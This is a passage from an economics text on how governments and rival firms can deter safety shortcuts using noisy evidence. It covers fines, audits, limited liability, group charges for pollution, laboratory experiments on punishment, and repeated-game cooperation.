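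This reasoning still holds when false alarms come from the inspections themselves. Suppose an audit finds fault with 60 per cent of firms that took shortcuts and 10 per cent of firms that did not. If the government audits every firm in every period, a fine of 2 creates an incentive of 1. If it audits each firm half the time, the rates fall to the 30 and 5 per cent of the running example, and the fine has to be 4 for the same incentive. With one audit in ten periods, it has to be 20. A careful firm expects to pay 0.2 in all three cases. However, complaints that arise without an audit do not become rarer when the government audits less. Cutting audits then lowers *q* proportionally more than *f*, and careful firms expect to pay more for the same incentive.

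Becker saw limits to the policy because offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Evidence on serious crimes in the United States seemed to fit that pattern. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe found in the laboratory that potential violators responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to how severe it was. In an experiment by Sousa (2010), sanctions failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free-riders often escaped.

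The most serious obstacle for firms is limited liability, an upper limit on what a firm can pay. In the running example, no firm earns more than 5 in a period, so a firm would need reserves to pay a fine of 12. If it can pay at most 3, the condition becomes 3(*q* − 0.05) ≥ 1. The detection rate must then be at least about 0.38 for mutual safe conduct to be an equilibrium, and at least about 0.72 for it to be risk-dominant. No detection rate makes safe conduct dominant, because even if every shortcut were fined, a firm that took one would expect to pay only 2.85 more in fines than a careful firm.

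The limit on what a firm can pay therefore sets a minimum rate of inspection. With the audits just described, the government has to audit each firm at least two-thirds of the time. It may also have to accept weaker proof, because when a firm can pay no more than 3, fining it after either sign is the only one of the three standards in the table that still deters anyone.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the same difficulty for people who cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage and spend too little on its safety. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability, which makes people pay for any accident they cause. Taking proper care removes liability under a negligence rule, as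 long as the court can tell who was careful, whereas under strict liability it only makes having to pay less likely.

An insurer can pay what a firm cannot, and Shavell shows that compulsory insurance works if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it makes matters worse. A company worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover may skimp on inspections and staff training because neither affects its premium. Without cover, it would at least have its own $200 million at stake. Where shortcuts are hard to observe, compulsory insurance could therefore remove what little incentive a firm has left to avoid them.

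Each firm could deposit 12 with the government or an escrow agent before it starts work and lose the money if a sign appears. The government could then collect the penalty even if the firm had spent its assets or moved the risky work into a subsidiary with none. But if tying up capital costs 5 per cent a period, the deposit costs each firm 0.6 on top of the 0.6 it expects to lose to false alarms, so its profit when both firms are safe falls from 4 to 2.8.

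Small firms may not be able to raise the deposit. Shavell makes this objection to a similar rule that requires anyone entering a risky business to have a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but have expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily have paid for the average harm they caused. Shavell (2005) again weighs this exclusion against the benefit of having fewer firms that take risks they cannot pay for. The earlier article's alternatives include making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and prosecuting individuals. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive and a poor response to evidence with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

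### Deciding whom to audit

Once the fine deters most shortcuts, most random audits are of careful firms. The government could instead audit only firms that have drawn a complaint. Suppose 30 per cent of firms that took a shortcut draw a complaint, as do 5 per cent of careful firms. Suppose also that an audit finds a shortcut at 60 per cent of the firms that took one and wrongly finds one at 10 per cent of careful firms. If the errors in complaints and audits are independent, a firm that took a shortcut pays the fine 18 per cent of the time and a careful firm 0.5 per cent.

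Auditing only firms that draw complaints, rather than auditing each firm half the time at random, raises the fine needed for an incentive of 1 from 4 to 5.7. But it lowers a careful firm's expected payment from 0.2 to 0.03, and the firm is audited in one period out of twenty instead of one in two. Targeting is therefore a good choice when firms can pay the larger fine. However, a firm that can prevent complaints is never audited. Keeping a few random audits guards against that.

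### Information from the firm and its employees

The firm usually has the best evidence of its own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a government can obtain some of that evidence without weakening deterrence. The government lets violators who report themselves pay the average fine they would otherwise have faced. Reporting leaves them no worse off, and the government does not need to investigate them. Violators who dislike risk also prefer a certain fine to an uncertain one with the same average. Governments often penalize failure to report as well. For example, US law provides for fines or imprisonment for failing to report a release of hazardous substances.

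With a fine of 12, a firm that has taken a shortcut expects to pay 3.6, so the government could let firms that confess settle for 3.6 or very slightly less. But if confessing cost only 2, a firm could plan to take a shortcut and confess, paying just 1.4 more than the 0.6 a careful firm expects to lose, and safe conduct would no longer be dominant. If confessing cost less than 0.6 and spared a firm any further fine, even careful firms would confess.

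In the running example, the offer saves nothing once the fine deters shortcuts, because nobody has one to report. The savings Kaplow and Shavell describe come from people who gain so much from a harmful act that they commit it despite the penalty. An industry probably has some firms like that, because precautions are unusually expensive for them. Their reports would leave inspectors more time for other firms and might allow somebody to repair the fault before an accident.

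Employees may report what their employer will not, and a reward can compensate them for the risk to their careers. Whether the reward helps depends on how it changes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose tips raise the detection rate from 30 to 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 7 per cent. The smallest fine that deters the shortcut then falls from 4 to 2.3, which a firm that can pay only 3 can afford. But if the reward also attracts so many groundless accusations that the false-alarm rate rises to 30 per cent, the fine has to be 5, and the government would do better to offer no reward. Paying only for tips that an audit confirms should discourage some of these accusations.

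The firm may try to bribe employees not to claim the reward. If a tip would cost it a fine of 4 and the only employee who knows about the shortcut could collect a reward of 1, the firm and the employee would both gain from a bribe of 2. If six employees knew and each could collect the reward by reporting first, the firm would have to pay each of them at least 1, for a total of at least 6, which is more than the fine. Rewards are therefore likely to work better against shortcuts that many people have to know about.

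### Hiding shortcuts and looking safe

A larger fine also makes it more profitable to avoid detection. Suppose a firm can spend 1 to conceal a shortcut, which halves the detection rate from 30 to 15 per cent. With a fine of 4, concealment would save the firm only 0.6 on average, so it is not worth the cost. Once the fine exceeds 6.7, concealment saves more than it costs, and each further unit of fine adds only 0.10 to the incentive to be safe, instead of 0.25.

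The fine needed to make mutual safe conduct risk-dominant therefore rises from 8 to 10, and the fine needed to make safe conduct dominant rises from 12 to 20. With a fine of 20, a careful firm expects to lose 1 unit per period to false alarms. Becker's advice to inspect rarely and fine heavily is thus least suitable where shortcuts are easy to conceal. A separate penalty for falsifying records or obstructing auditors may do more good than a larger fine for the shortcut.

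Careful firms also have a reason to spend on appearances. At a fine of 12, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent saves a firm 0.48 per period. If it does this by keeping better records of tests it really ran, the evidence improves. But a careless firm may be able to buy equally polished records, in which case both firms' spending on records does nothing for safety. If the records cut the careless firm's detection rate from 30 to 20 per cent, the difference between the two firms' rates shrinks to 0.19, and the fine must rise to almost 16 to make safe conduct dominant.

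### Experiments with uncertain evidence

So far the government has fixed the fine in advance. People who choose for themselves whom to punish may use unreliable evidence badly, as Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found in an experiment (*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, 2010). In Bonn, 192 participants, mostly students, played in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each period, a player received 20 units and could put any number of them into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor lost 0.6.

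Players then saw a figure for what each of the others had given. Depending on the treatment, the figure was correct 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time, and otherwise it was a random wrong number. In three of the four treatments, players could use a separate allowance of 10 units to punish one another, and each unit they spent took 3 from the target.

| Accuracy of the figures | Punishment possible | How often players punished | Average contribution | Average earnings |
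|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 12.8% | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 17.5% | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 25.2% | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | – | 8.8 | 35.3 |

Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished about twice as often when the figures were 50 per cent accurate as when they were 100 per cent accurate, although each punishment was slightly milder. They had expected players to hold back when the figures were unreliable. After being punished, free-riders gave more in the next period, but people who had given at least the average gave less. With the least accurate figures, groups would have earned more if nobody had been able to punish.

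Even 10 per cent noise did some harm. In the last five periods, groups with perfect information achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, while groups with information that was 90 per cent accurate achieved 44 per cent, a difference that was only marginally significant. Grechenig and colleagues concluded that it is probably best to prevent sanctions when information is poor, for instance by requiring a high standard of proof.

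Ten periods may be too few for punishment to repay its costs. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports a longer experiment in Sydney, in which 339 students played in groups of three for 50 rounds. A player either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which gave each group member 10. In the noisy treatments, the public record wrongly listed 10 per cent of contributions as "no contribution". It never listed a failure to contribute as a contribution, so *q* was 1 and *f* was 0.10. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target under the regular rule and 6 under the strong one.

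| | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records were noisy, regular punishment raised contributions but left players with lower earnings than if they could not punish. The drop in earnings was statistically significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison of groups. With strong punishment, players earned about as much as they did without punishment. Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round, and wrong records led to more contributors being punished.

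The detection condition helps explain why the regular rule did badly. A player gained 10 tokens by not contributing, so with these error rates the deduction after a bad record had to be at least 11 tokens larger than the deduction after a good one. In the averages Ambrus and Greiner report, the gap was only about 5 tokens under the regular rule and 8 under the strong one. Players who cooperated must have had other reasons, such as encouraging others to contribute in later rounds.

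These experiments understate how well fines would work, because the tokens deducted from a player went to nobody. If the group had received them and behaved in the same way, average earnings under noisy regular punishment would have been about 23.4 instead of 19.1, which is more than groups earned without punishment. The same adjustment to Grechenig and colleagues' results at 50 per cent accuracy gives about 35.3, the same as groups earned without punishment. A government that collects fines can therefore tolerate some noise, but if its signals were as poor as those in Bonn, fines would bring no net gain.

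Later experiments changed who decides on the punishment. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) had groups vote on whether to punish a member. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether records were accurate or noisy, mainly because it reduced the punishment of people who had contributed. Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that giving the power to a single player stopped perverse punishment under noise but did not increase cooperation. Firms that agree to fine one another on doubtful evidence should probably decide each case together rather than leave it to a rival that might gain from the fine.

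## Charging the whole group when no culprit can be identified

An audit or a complaint points to a particular firm, but some accidents leave only the damage as evidence, as when the three ranchers' cattle got into a field at night. Suppose an accident that hurts outsiders happens in 2 per cent of periods if neither firm takes a shortcut, 12 per cent if one does and 22 per cent if both do. Nobody can tell afterwards whether a shortcut caused the accident, or whose it was.

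The government can still impose a group charge, which every firm pays after an accident whether or not it took a shortcut. Each shortcut makes an accident 10 percentage points more likely, so with a charge of *C* per firm, a shortcut costs the firm that takes it an extra 0.10*C* on average. When *C* is 10, this equals the gain from defecting, 1, so mutual safe conduct becomes an equilibrium. When *C* is 30, it equals the cost of cooperating alone, 3, so safe conduct becomes dominant.

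| Charge per firm | Incentive to be safe | Average payment when both are safe | How sure a firm must be that its rival is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | No level is enough |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.60 | Any level is enough |

Two careful firms each pay 0.2 on average under the group charge of 10. They would pay the same under the earlier individual fine of 4, because a shortcut makes accidents and warning signs each six times as likely. If a careful firm has a careless rival, it still pays 0.2 on average under the individual fine but 1.2 under the group charge, which lowers its payoff from −1 to −2.2.

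### Why splitting the bill fails

Suppose each accident does 12 units of harm to outsiders, and a shortcut by either of two firms raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. If the firms split the bill, each pays 6. A shortcut then adds only 0.6 to a firm's expected charges, less than the 1 it gains, so both firms take shortcuts. If each firm pays the full 12, a shortcut adds 1.2, so it is an equilibrium for both firms to operate safely, but the government collects 24 for 12 units of harm.

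Dividing the 12 differently does not help. If A pays 8 and B pays 4, their incentives are 0.8 and 0.4. The two incentives always add up to 1.2, but they need to add up to at least 2. Payments between the firms in periods without an accident cannot raise the total either, since one firm receives whatever the other pays. The obstacle is budget balance, which here means that the firms' payments must exactly cover the bill.

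Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this result for teams that share what they produce. In his model, each member chooses a costly level of effort that nobody else can see. Output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, and the members divide all of it by a rule that depends only on the total. No such rule makes it an equilibrium for members to choose the efficient efforts, which maximise output minus the cost of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof.

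At the efficient level of effort, the last bit of effort adds as much to output as it costs the member who makes it. A member who slacks just enough to lower output by 1 therefore saves about 1 in effort, and deterring this requires cutting that member's pay by about 1. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay has to fall by that much, so a team of *n* members must lose about *n* in total. But the members share all the output, so their total pay falls by only 1, which is enough only in a team of one.

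Border also gives a shorter argument, which he labels a "fake proof". Each member's pay would have to rise by 1 for every extra unit of output, but their total pay can rise by only 1. This rules out smooth sharing rules but not bonuses that jump at some level of output. The full proof rules out both, as long as the members still divide all the output.

A group bonus can sustain effort if the partners don't always keep the whole output. Suppose two partners can produce 20 with efforts that cost them 6 each. Each gets 8 if output reaches 20 and nothing if it falls short. If both work, each gains 2, and a partner who slacks even slightly loses the whole bonus, so both working is an equilibrium. Someone outside the partnership must receive the remaining 4, or the full output if it is only 19. If the partners could decide afterwards, they would rather share the 19 than give it up, and a partner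 who expected that would lose less by slacking.

The scheme therefore needs an outsider who keeps the surplus. Holmstrom saw this as a reason firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers may have an advantage over partnerships. In the accident example, the government is the outsider and keeps the extra 12.

The outsider also has a reason to undermine cooperation. In the partnership, it gets 4 if the partners succeed and 19 if they narrowly fail, so it would profit from paying one of them 9 to slack. An industry body that kept the surplus from group charges would gain from accidents, so it should have no say in whether an event counts as an accident.

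### When a balanced scheme can work

The theorem applies when members can adjust their effort by small amounts, so that the last bit of effort is only just worthwhile. A firm either takes a shortcut or doesn't, so an equal split can deter shortcuts if the harm is large enough. If each accident did 20 units of harm instead of 12, the expected harm from one shortcut would be 2, twice what a firm gains from it, and charging each firm 10 would be enough. In general, *n* identical firms can split the bill equally and still be deterred if the expected harm from one shortcut is at least *n* times the gain. With ten firms and the same effect on accidents, each accident would have to do 100 units of harm.

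Legros and Matthews (1993) found that many partnerships can be fully efficient with a balanced budget when chance plays no part in the outcome. If members choose among a limited number of actions, slacking by different people usually produces different totals. An output of 17 might mean that A slacked, and an output of 16 that B did, so the culprit can compensate the other. Efficiency is also possible when output depends on whoever does least. One member's slacking then wastes everyone else's effort, and the loss is large enough to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter it. In a wider class of partnerships, members can get close to efficiency if one of them takes an inefficient action with a small probability. How close they get depends on how much they can afford to pay.

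With random accidents, a balanced scheme needs evidence that helps to tell the firms apart. *Efficiency in partnerships* (Legros and Matsushima, 1991) gives the exact condition for efficiency when chance affects the outcome. The type of accident can provide this evidence if, for example, A's shortcuts add 8 percentage points to the probability of a leak and 2 to that of a fire, while B's do the reverse. After a leak, A pays 13 and B receives 1; after a fire, B pays 13 and A receives 1. The net payment is always equal to the bill of 12. A shortcut raises A's expected payment by 0.08 × 13 − 0.02 × 1 = 1.02, just enough to deter it.

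In *Joint Production in Teams*, Battaglini calculated how many separate measures of joint output a balanced scheme generally needs. If each member makes one choice on a continuous scale, a team of two needs at least three measures, and a larger team needs at least two. The leaks and fires are enough for A and B because each firm has only two actions. A regulator might therefore do better to record accidents in more detail than to look for a better way to divide the bill.

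### A charge on total pollution

Governments face the same problem when fertiliser and soil run off many farms into one stream. Water samples show how polluted the stream is but not which farm is responsible, and the weather affects the result. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, adapted Holmstrom's idea to this case, and the 1988 journal version became the starting point for later work.

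The authority sets a target for total pollution. If the actual level is *x* and the target is *x̄*, farm *i* pays

*t*ᵢ(*x* − *x̄*), plus a fixed penalty *k*ᵢ if *x* is above the target.

When the stream is cleaner than the target, the first term is negative and the farm receives money. Either part alone can induce efficient precautions. The rate *t* must equal the whole harm from one more unit of pollution, for every farm. The fixed penalty *k* must equal the cost of the last unit of precaution divided by the resulting increase in the probability of meeting the target. The charge of 10 in the running example is calculated the same way as *k*, by dividing the firm's cost of safe conduct, 1, by the 0.10 reduction in the probability of an accident.

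Farmers can choose whichever precautions are cheapest on their land, and the authority only has to test the water. Setting the rates is harder, because the authority has to know each farm's costs and how its runoff affects the stream. Segerson also warned that charging farms different rates might be illegal. The payments for clean water can be expensive, because every farm is paid for the whole improvement. A fixed penalty avoids that expense, and combining the two lets the authority keep *t* low and provide the rest of the incentive with *k*.

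Segerson and Wu (2006) proposed letting polluters act voluntarily under the threat of a group tax. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory tests in which the outcome depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could communicate.

In 1991, Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed a scheme meant to balance the budget. The authority subsidises pollution control, and if total pollution is too high, it fines one firm at random and gives the money to the others. Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992), in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms*, showed that this cannot work if firms care only about average payments. With two firms, each is as likely to receive the fine as to pay it, so on average the fine costs them nothing.

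The random fine can work if the authority keeps the money. Fining one of the two firms 20 at random then gives each the same average incentive as charging both 10. The random fine can also work with a balanced budget if firms dislike risk enough, because the uncertainty hurts each firm without benefiting its rivals. This balanced-budget version may suit a family farm better than a company whose shareholders can spread their investments.

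### What groups did in the laboratory

*Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) tested the charge without a fixed penalty, using a design from a 2002 experiment. Each of six players chose a number from 0 to 100, and higher numbers earned that player more. Each player then paid 0.3 for every unit by which the group's total exceeded a target of 150, or received 0.3 for every unit below it. Without the charge, all six would have chosen 100, for a total of 600. The charge made 25 each player's best choice whatever the others did, so the group would meet the target exactly if everyone chose it.

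Groups of identical players who knew one another's payoffs averaged 158. Groups whose members had different payoffs averaged 170 with full information and 197 when players knew neither the size of the group nor the others' payoffs. Each kind had only three groups, so the differences are uncertain, but all the averages were far below 600.

Individuals often departed from their best choice even when the group came close to the target. Spraggon (1999), in *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups*, attributed this to mistakes and a preference for equity. In the case of pollution, these departures mainly raise costs, since some firms cut pollution too much and others too little. They would matter more if one firm's lapse could cause a disaster that another's extra caution could not prevent.

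Fixed fines are less reliable because they usually leave several equilibria. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) tested two versions of such a fine on pairs of Costa Rican coffee-mill managers or students. Each player chose to remove between 0 and 3 units of pollution and received a subsidy for what they removed, but the pair was fined if it removed fewer than 4 units in total. In one version the players shared the fine, and in the other a random draw decided who paid it.

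Each player earned 74 if both removed 2 units and 47 if both removed 1. If only one player removed 2, that player earned 32 and the partner earned 72. The game is a Stag Hunt when limited to these two choices, and a player had to be at least 88 per cent sure that the partner would remove 2 to prefer removing 2 as well.

| Participants | Rule played first | Pairs in which both removed 2 | Rule played second | Pairs in which both removed 2 |
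|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | Shared fine | 13–38% | Random fine | 50–69% |
| 21 pairs of students | Shared fine | 33–38% | Random fine | 33–57% |
| 16 pairs of students | Random fine | 31–38% | Shared fine | 50–63% |

The ranges cover the five rounds of each game. Whichever rule came second generally did better, so practice seems to have mattered more than the choice of fine. Managers who missed the efficient outcome were about as likely to remove too much as too little, while students mostly removed too little. Some participants complained privately that a random fine was unfair to a player who had done enough.

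In *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, experience made players even more inclined to remove too little pollution under both collective and random fines. Players made the efficient choice more often under a charge that varied with total pollution, although they tended to remove slightly too much.

Allowing players to talk reverses the ranking of the schemes. *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2002) found that without discussion, groups met the target under the tax and subsidy but missed it under a fixed penalty or under both schemes together. When groups could talk, the fixed penalty and the combined scheme worked much better, but groups cut pollution far too much under the tax and subsidy.

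Under Spraggon's payoffs, each of the six players earns 13.75 if all choose 25, but 50 if all choose 0, because each is subsidized for the whole group's restraint. A group that can talk may therefore agree to choose 0 and collect the subsidy. The government would then be paying for precautions that cost more than they are worth.

Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, also found that groups whose members could talk cut pollution too much, and showed that a government could correct this by scaling the tax. They proposed dividing the rate by the number of firms. This deliberately charges each firm only a share of the full rate and relies on the firms to cooperate.

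Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, tested this lower rate on groups of eight students over 24 periods. Each student invested between 0 and 20 tokens, and each token did 52 units of harm. Every member paid 6.5 for each token by which the group's total exceeded 64. Self-interested players would invest 19 each, or 152 in total, while a group that maximised its joint earnings would invest 64 in total. In some groups, members could exchange written messages before every fourth period.

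| Communication | Groups | Average total, periods 5–20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 110.1 |
| Free | 8 | 84.7 |
| Compulsory, costing each member 200 points | 4 | 91.3 |
| By majority vote, costing each supporter 10 points | 4 | 89.7 |
| By majority vote, costing each supporter 200 points | 4 | 108.6 |

Only free communication significantly reduced the total compared with no communication, and in a direct comparison of groups the effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Groups that had to vote for talks costing 200 points held them once in 16 opportunities. Sarr and colleagues concluded that making communication costly limits its benefit. That is plausible for groups that had to vote for the expensive talks, but compulsory paid talks did nearly as well as free ones, and four groups are too few to establish a difference. Even groups that talked for free stayed about a third above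 the target, so the lower rate is risky when exceeding the target is dangerous.

### Objections to charging everyone

A group charge takes money from firms that did nothing wrong. The government can return some of it through a flat rebate, which does not affect conduct because firms receive it whether or not there is an accident. With a charge of 12, two careful firms together pay an average of 0.48 a period, while outsiders suffer average harm of 0.24. If the government gives each firm 0.12 every period, it keeps just enough to compensate the victims over time. This does not contradict Holmstrom's theorem, which applies when the budget must balance after every outcome, because this budget balances only on average.

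A careful firm with a careless rival pays 1.44 a period on average, and the rebate does little to help it. But the charge gives the careful firm a reason to watch its rival, and it may know more about the business than any inspector does. Exempting firms that can prove they took precautions would also help, although a group charge is hardly needed when firms have such proof.

Shared liability also gives all the firms a reason to hide an accident, whereas if only the culprit pays, its rival gains by exposing it. If two firms are each charged 12 for an accident that does 12 of harm, together they save 24 by hiding it, so they could offer the victim up to twice the harm to keep quiet. Group charges are therefore safer where outsiders can measure the damage themselves, as they can in a stream.

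Splitting the bill weakens each firm's incentive as the number of firms grows. If ten firms split a bill of 12 and each shortcut still adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an accident, each firm's incentive is only 0.12. If every firm pays the full 12, the incentive stays at 1.2, but the government collects 120 after each accident, and each careless firm adds 1.2 to a careful firm's average payment. If the industry is so large that each firm's shortcut adds only 1 percentage point, the smallest useful charge rises from 10 to 100, which few firms could pay.

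Firms also learn little from accidents when they are rare. A firm that takes a shortcut for five periods while its rival is careful has a 53 per cent chance of seeing no accident, compared with 90 per cent if both are careful. Firms therefore can't tell much about who is being careful from a run without accidents, and may conclude that shortcuts are safe. The government will also struggle to tell whether its charge is working. Alpízar and colleagues argue for giving firms time to learn before judging such a policy, but their players saw the result of every choice within minutes, whereas an industry with rare accidents could need decades.

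### When an accident destroys those who would pay

A charge deters a firm only to the extent that the firm can still pay after an accident. Suppose three-quarters of accidents would wipe out both firms, whoever caused them. A shortcut then adds only 2.5 percentage points to the probability of having to pay, so the smallest charge that deters shortcuts rises from 10 to 40. If every accident would destroy both firms, a charge collected afterward has no deterrent effect. Firms would still fear their own ruin, which the payoffs in the running example already include, but they would ignore the harm to everyone else.

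The government can instead charge for near misses, which happen more often than accidents and leave the firms able to pay. Suppose a near miss occurs in 10 per cent of periods when both firms are safe, 30 per cent when one takes a shortcut and 50 per cent when both do. A charge of 5 per firm then makes mutual safe conduct an equilibrium, and a charge of 15 makes safe conduct dominant. For the same incentive, careful firms pay an average of 0.5, compared with 0.2 under the accident charge, because near misses are a less reliable sign of shortcuts.

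For the charge to work, near misses must also have the same causes as disasters. If near misses mostly come from small lapses, firms will fix those lapses and may neglect the rare fault that could destroy the firms. Firms are often the first to know about a near miss and would gain by concealing it, so a charge on reported near misses could leave the government with less warning than before. Sensors or inspectors that the firms do not control would reduce that problem.

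Deposits paid in advance stop owners from escaping the charge by letting the firm fail. But a deposit forfeited only after an accident adds no deterrence if the accident would kill the owners or make their money worthless, because they would lose the money even if they had kept it. For the deposit to deter them, they must stand to lose it earlier, after a near miss or a failed inspection, while they can still use the money.

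## Enforcing payments through repeated dealings

Taxes, fines and deposits need somebody with the power to collect them. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can do without a collector, because each can punish the other by no longer cooperating. Suppose A and B play the running example in every period and can see what the other did. Both stay safe until one takes a shortcut, and from then on both take shortcuts. A firm that cheats gains 1 now but earns 2 instead of 4 in every later period.

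Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what one unit of profit next period is worth today. It falls as interest rates rise and as the firms become more likely to stop dealing with each other. Losing 2 in every later period costs a firm 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so cheating for a gain of 1 doesn't pay when δ is at least 1/3. For any payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The threshold of 1/3 isn't very demanding, since δ is still 0.36 with interest at 10 per cent a period and a 60 per cent chance each period that the firms' dealings end.

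The same threat of ending cooperation can enforce a promised payment in place of a court or escrow agent. A firm that owes its rival money will pay if refusing would end cooperation that is worth more to it than the debt. But when each firm can see the other's conduct, the firms have little use for payments, because the threat already deters shortcuts.

### Price wars that nobody caused

This changes when the evidence of cheating is poor. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members secretly choose how much to sell and then see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member sold too much or that demand was weak. The members therefore agree that if the price falls below a set level, they will all compete for a fixed number of periods before cooperating again.

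In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every member can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They must still fight a price war, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. Occasional price wars can therefore be part of how a cartel works rather than evidence that it has broken down.

To apply this to A and B, suppose both see a warning sign that points to neither of them, with detection rate *q* and false-alarm rate *f*. After a sign, both firms take shortcuts for long enough to cost each of them *K* in today's money. By the detection condition for fines, with lost cooperation in place of the fine, *K* must be at least (T − R)/(*q* − *f*). But careful firms also see the sign with probability *f*, so each of them loses on average, per period,

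*f*(T − R)/(*q* − *f*).

With *q* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05, *K* is 4 and the loss is 0.2, so cooperation is worth 3.8 a period instead of 4. A careful firm would also pay 0.2 on average under a fine, but that money would go to someone, whereas the loss here benefits no one. The loss does not depend on δ, so even extremely patient firms cannot avoid it under this kind of scheme.

They do need some patience, because *K* cannot exceed the value of all future cooperation. That value is now 1.8δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 4 only if δ is at least about 0.69. At 0.69, one sign has to end cooperation forever. If δ is 0.9, three periods of shortcuts are enough punishment, and two careful firms spend about 3 periods in every 23 punishing each other even though neither has defected.

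The next table applies the formula to other evidence that does not identify a firm, including the two independent signs and the accidents from the earlier examples.

| Evidence that triggers the punishment | *q* | *f* | Punishment needed | Value of cooperation | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two signs | 51% | 9.75% | 2.4 | 3.76 | 0.58 |
| One sign | 30% | 5% | 4 | 3.80 | 0.69 |
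| An accident | 12% | 2% | 10 | 3.80 | 0.85 |
| Both signs together | 9% | 0.25% | 11.4 | 3.97 | 0.85 |
| A weak sign | 7.5% | 5% | 40 | 2.00 | None |

Patient firms do best with a strict standard of proof, because they can rely on a rare but severe punishment. With the weak sign, the loss is 2 and cooperation is worth no more than mutual shortcuts, so no amount of patience helps. In general, for cooperation to be worth more than mutual shortcuts, *q*/*f* has to exceed 1 + (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1.5 in the running example.

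Another weakness of any such scheme is that, after a false alarm, both firms know that nobody cheated and both would gain by forgiving each other. If they expect to forgive, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating.

### Why it can help to wait

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that faster information can make cooperation harder. It compared the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before players see the evidence. When players observe one another perfectly, all three have the same effect. When the evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but if the interest rate is already low, the other two changes always make it harder.

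To see the effect of delay, suppose A and B learn only at the end of every second period whether a sign appeared in each of the last two, and punish each other only if it appeared in both. The chance of that is 0.25 per cent if both firms are always safe and 1.5 per cent if one of them takes a single shortcut. The punishment then has to cost 1/0.0125 = 80 instead of 4. Careful firms lose 80 × 0.0025 = 0.2 on average every two periods, or 0.1 per period.

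This works only with a delay. If the firms learned after the first period that no sign had appeared, they would know that neither could be punished at the end of the second, and both would take shortcuts. A three-period delay would cut the loss to about 0.07 a period, but the punishment would have to cost 1,600. Two-period reviews already require a discount factor of almost 0.98, so only very patient firms can use them.

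Fudenberg and Koh found that a shorter lag helps firms pace an AI race, but in their model each firm sees its rival's deployed capability without error. When inspectors' reports are often wrong, it may be better to collect several before anyone reacts, unless the reports concern a danger that must be fixed at once.

### Paying the rival instead of ending cooperation

Now suppose each firm has its own sign, again with rates of 30 and 5 per cent. If the firms ended cooperation whenever either sign appeared, they would have nearly twice as many false alarms as with one shared sign, and cooperation would be worth only about 3.59.

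They can instead agree that a flagged firm pays its rival 4. A shortcut then adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to a firm's expected payments, just enough to deter it. A careful firm pays 0.2 a period on average and receives 0.2 from its rival, so it keeps the full 4 from cooperation. The firms still need to threaten to end cooperation, but only to make a flagged firm pay. Future cooperation is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) more than mutual shortcuts, which is at least the payment of 4 when δ is 2/3 or more.

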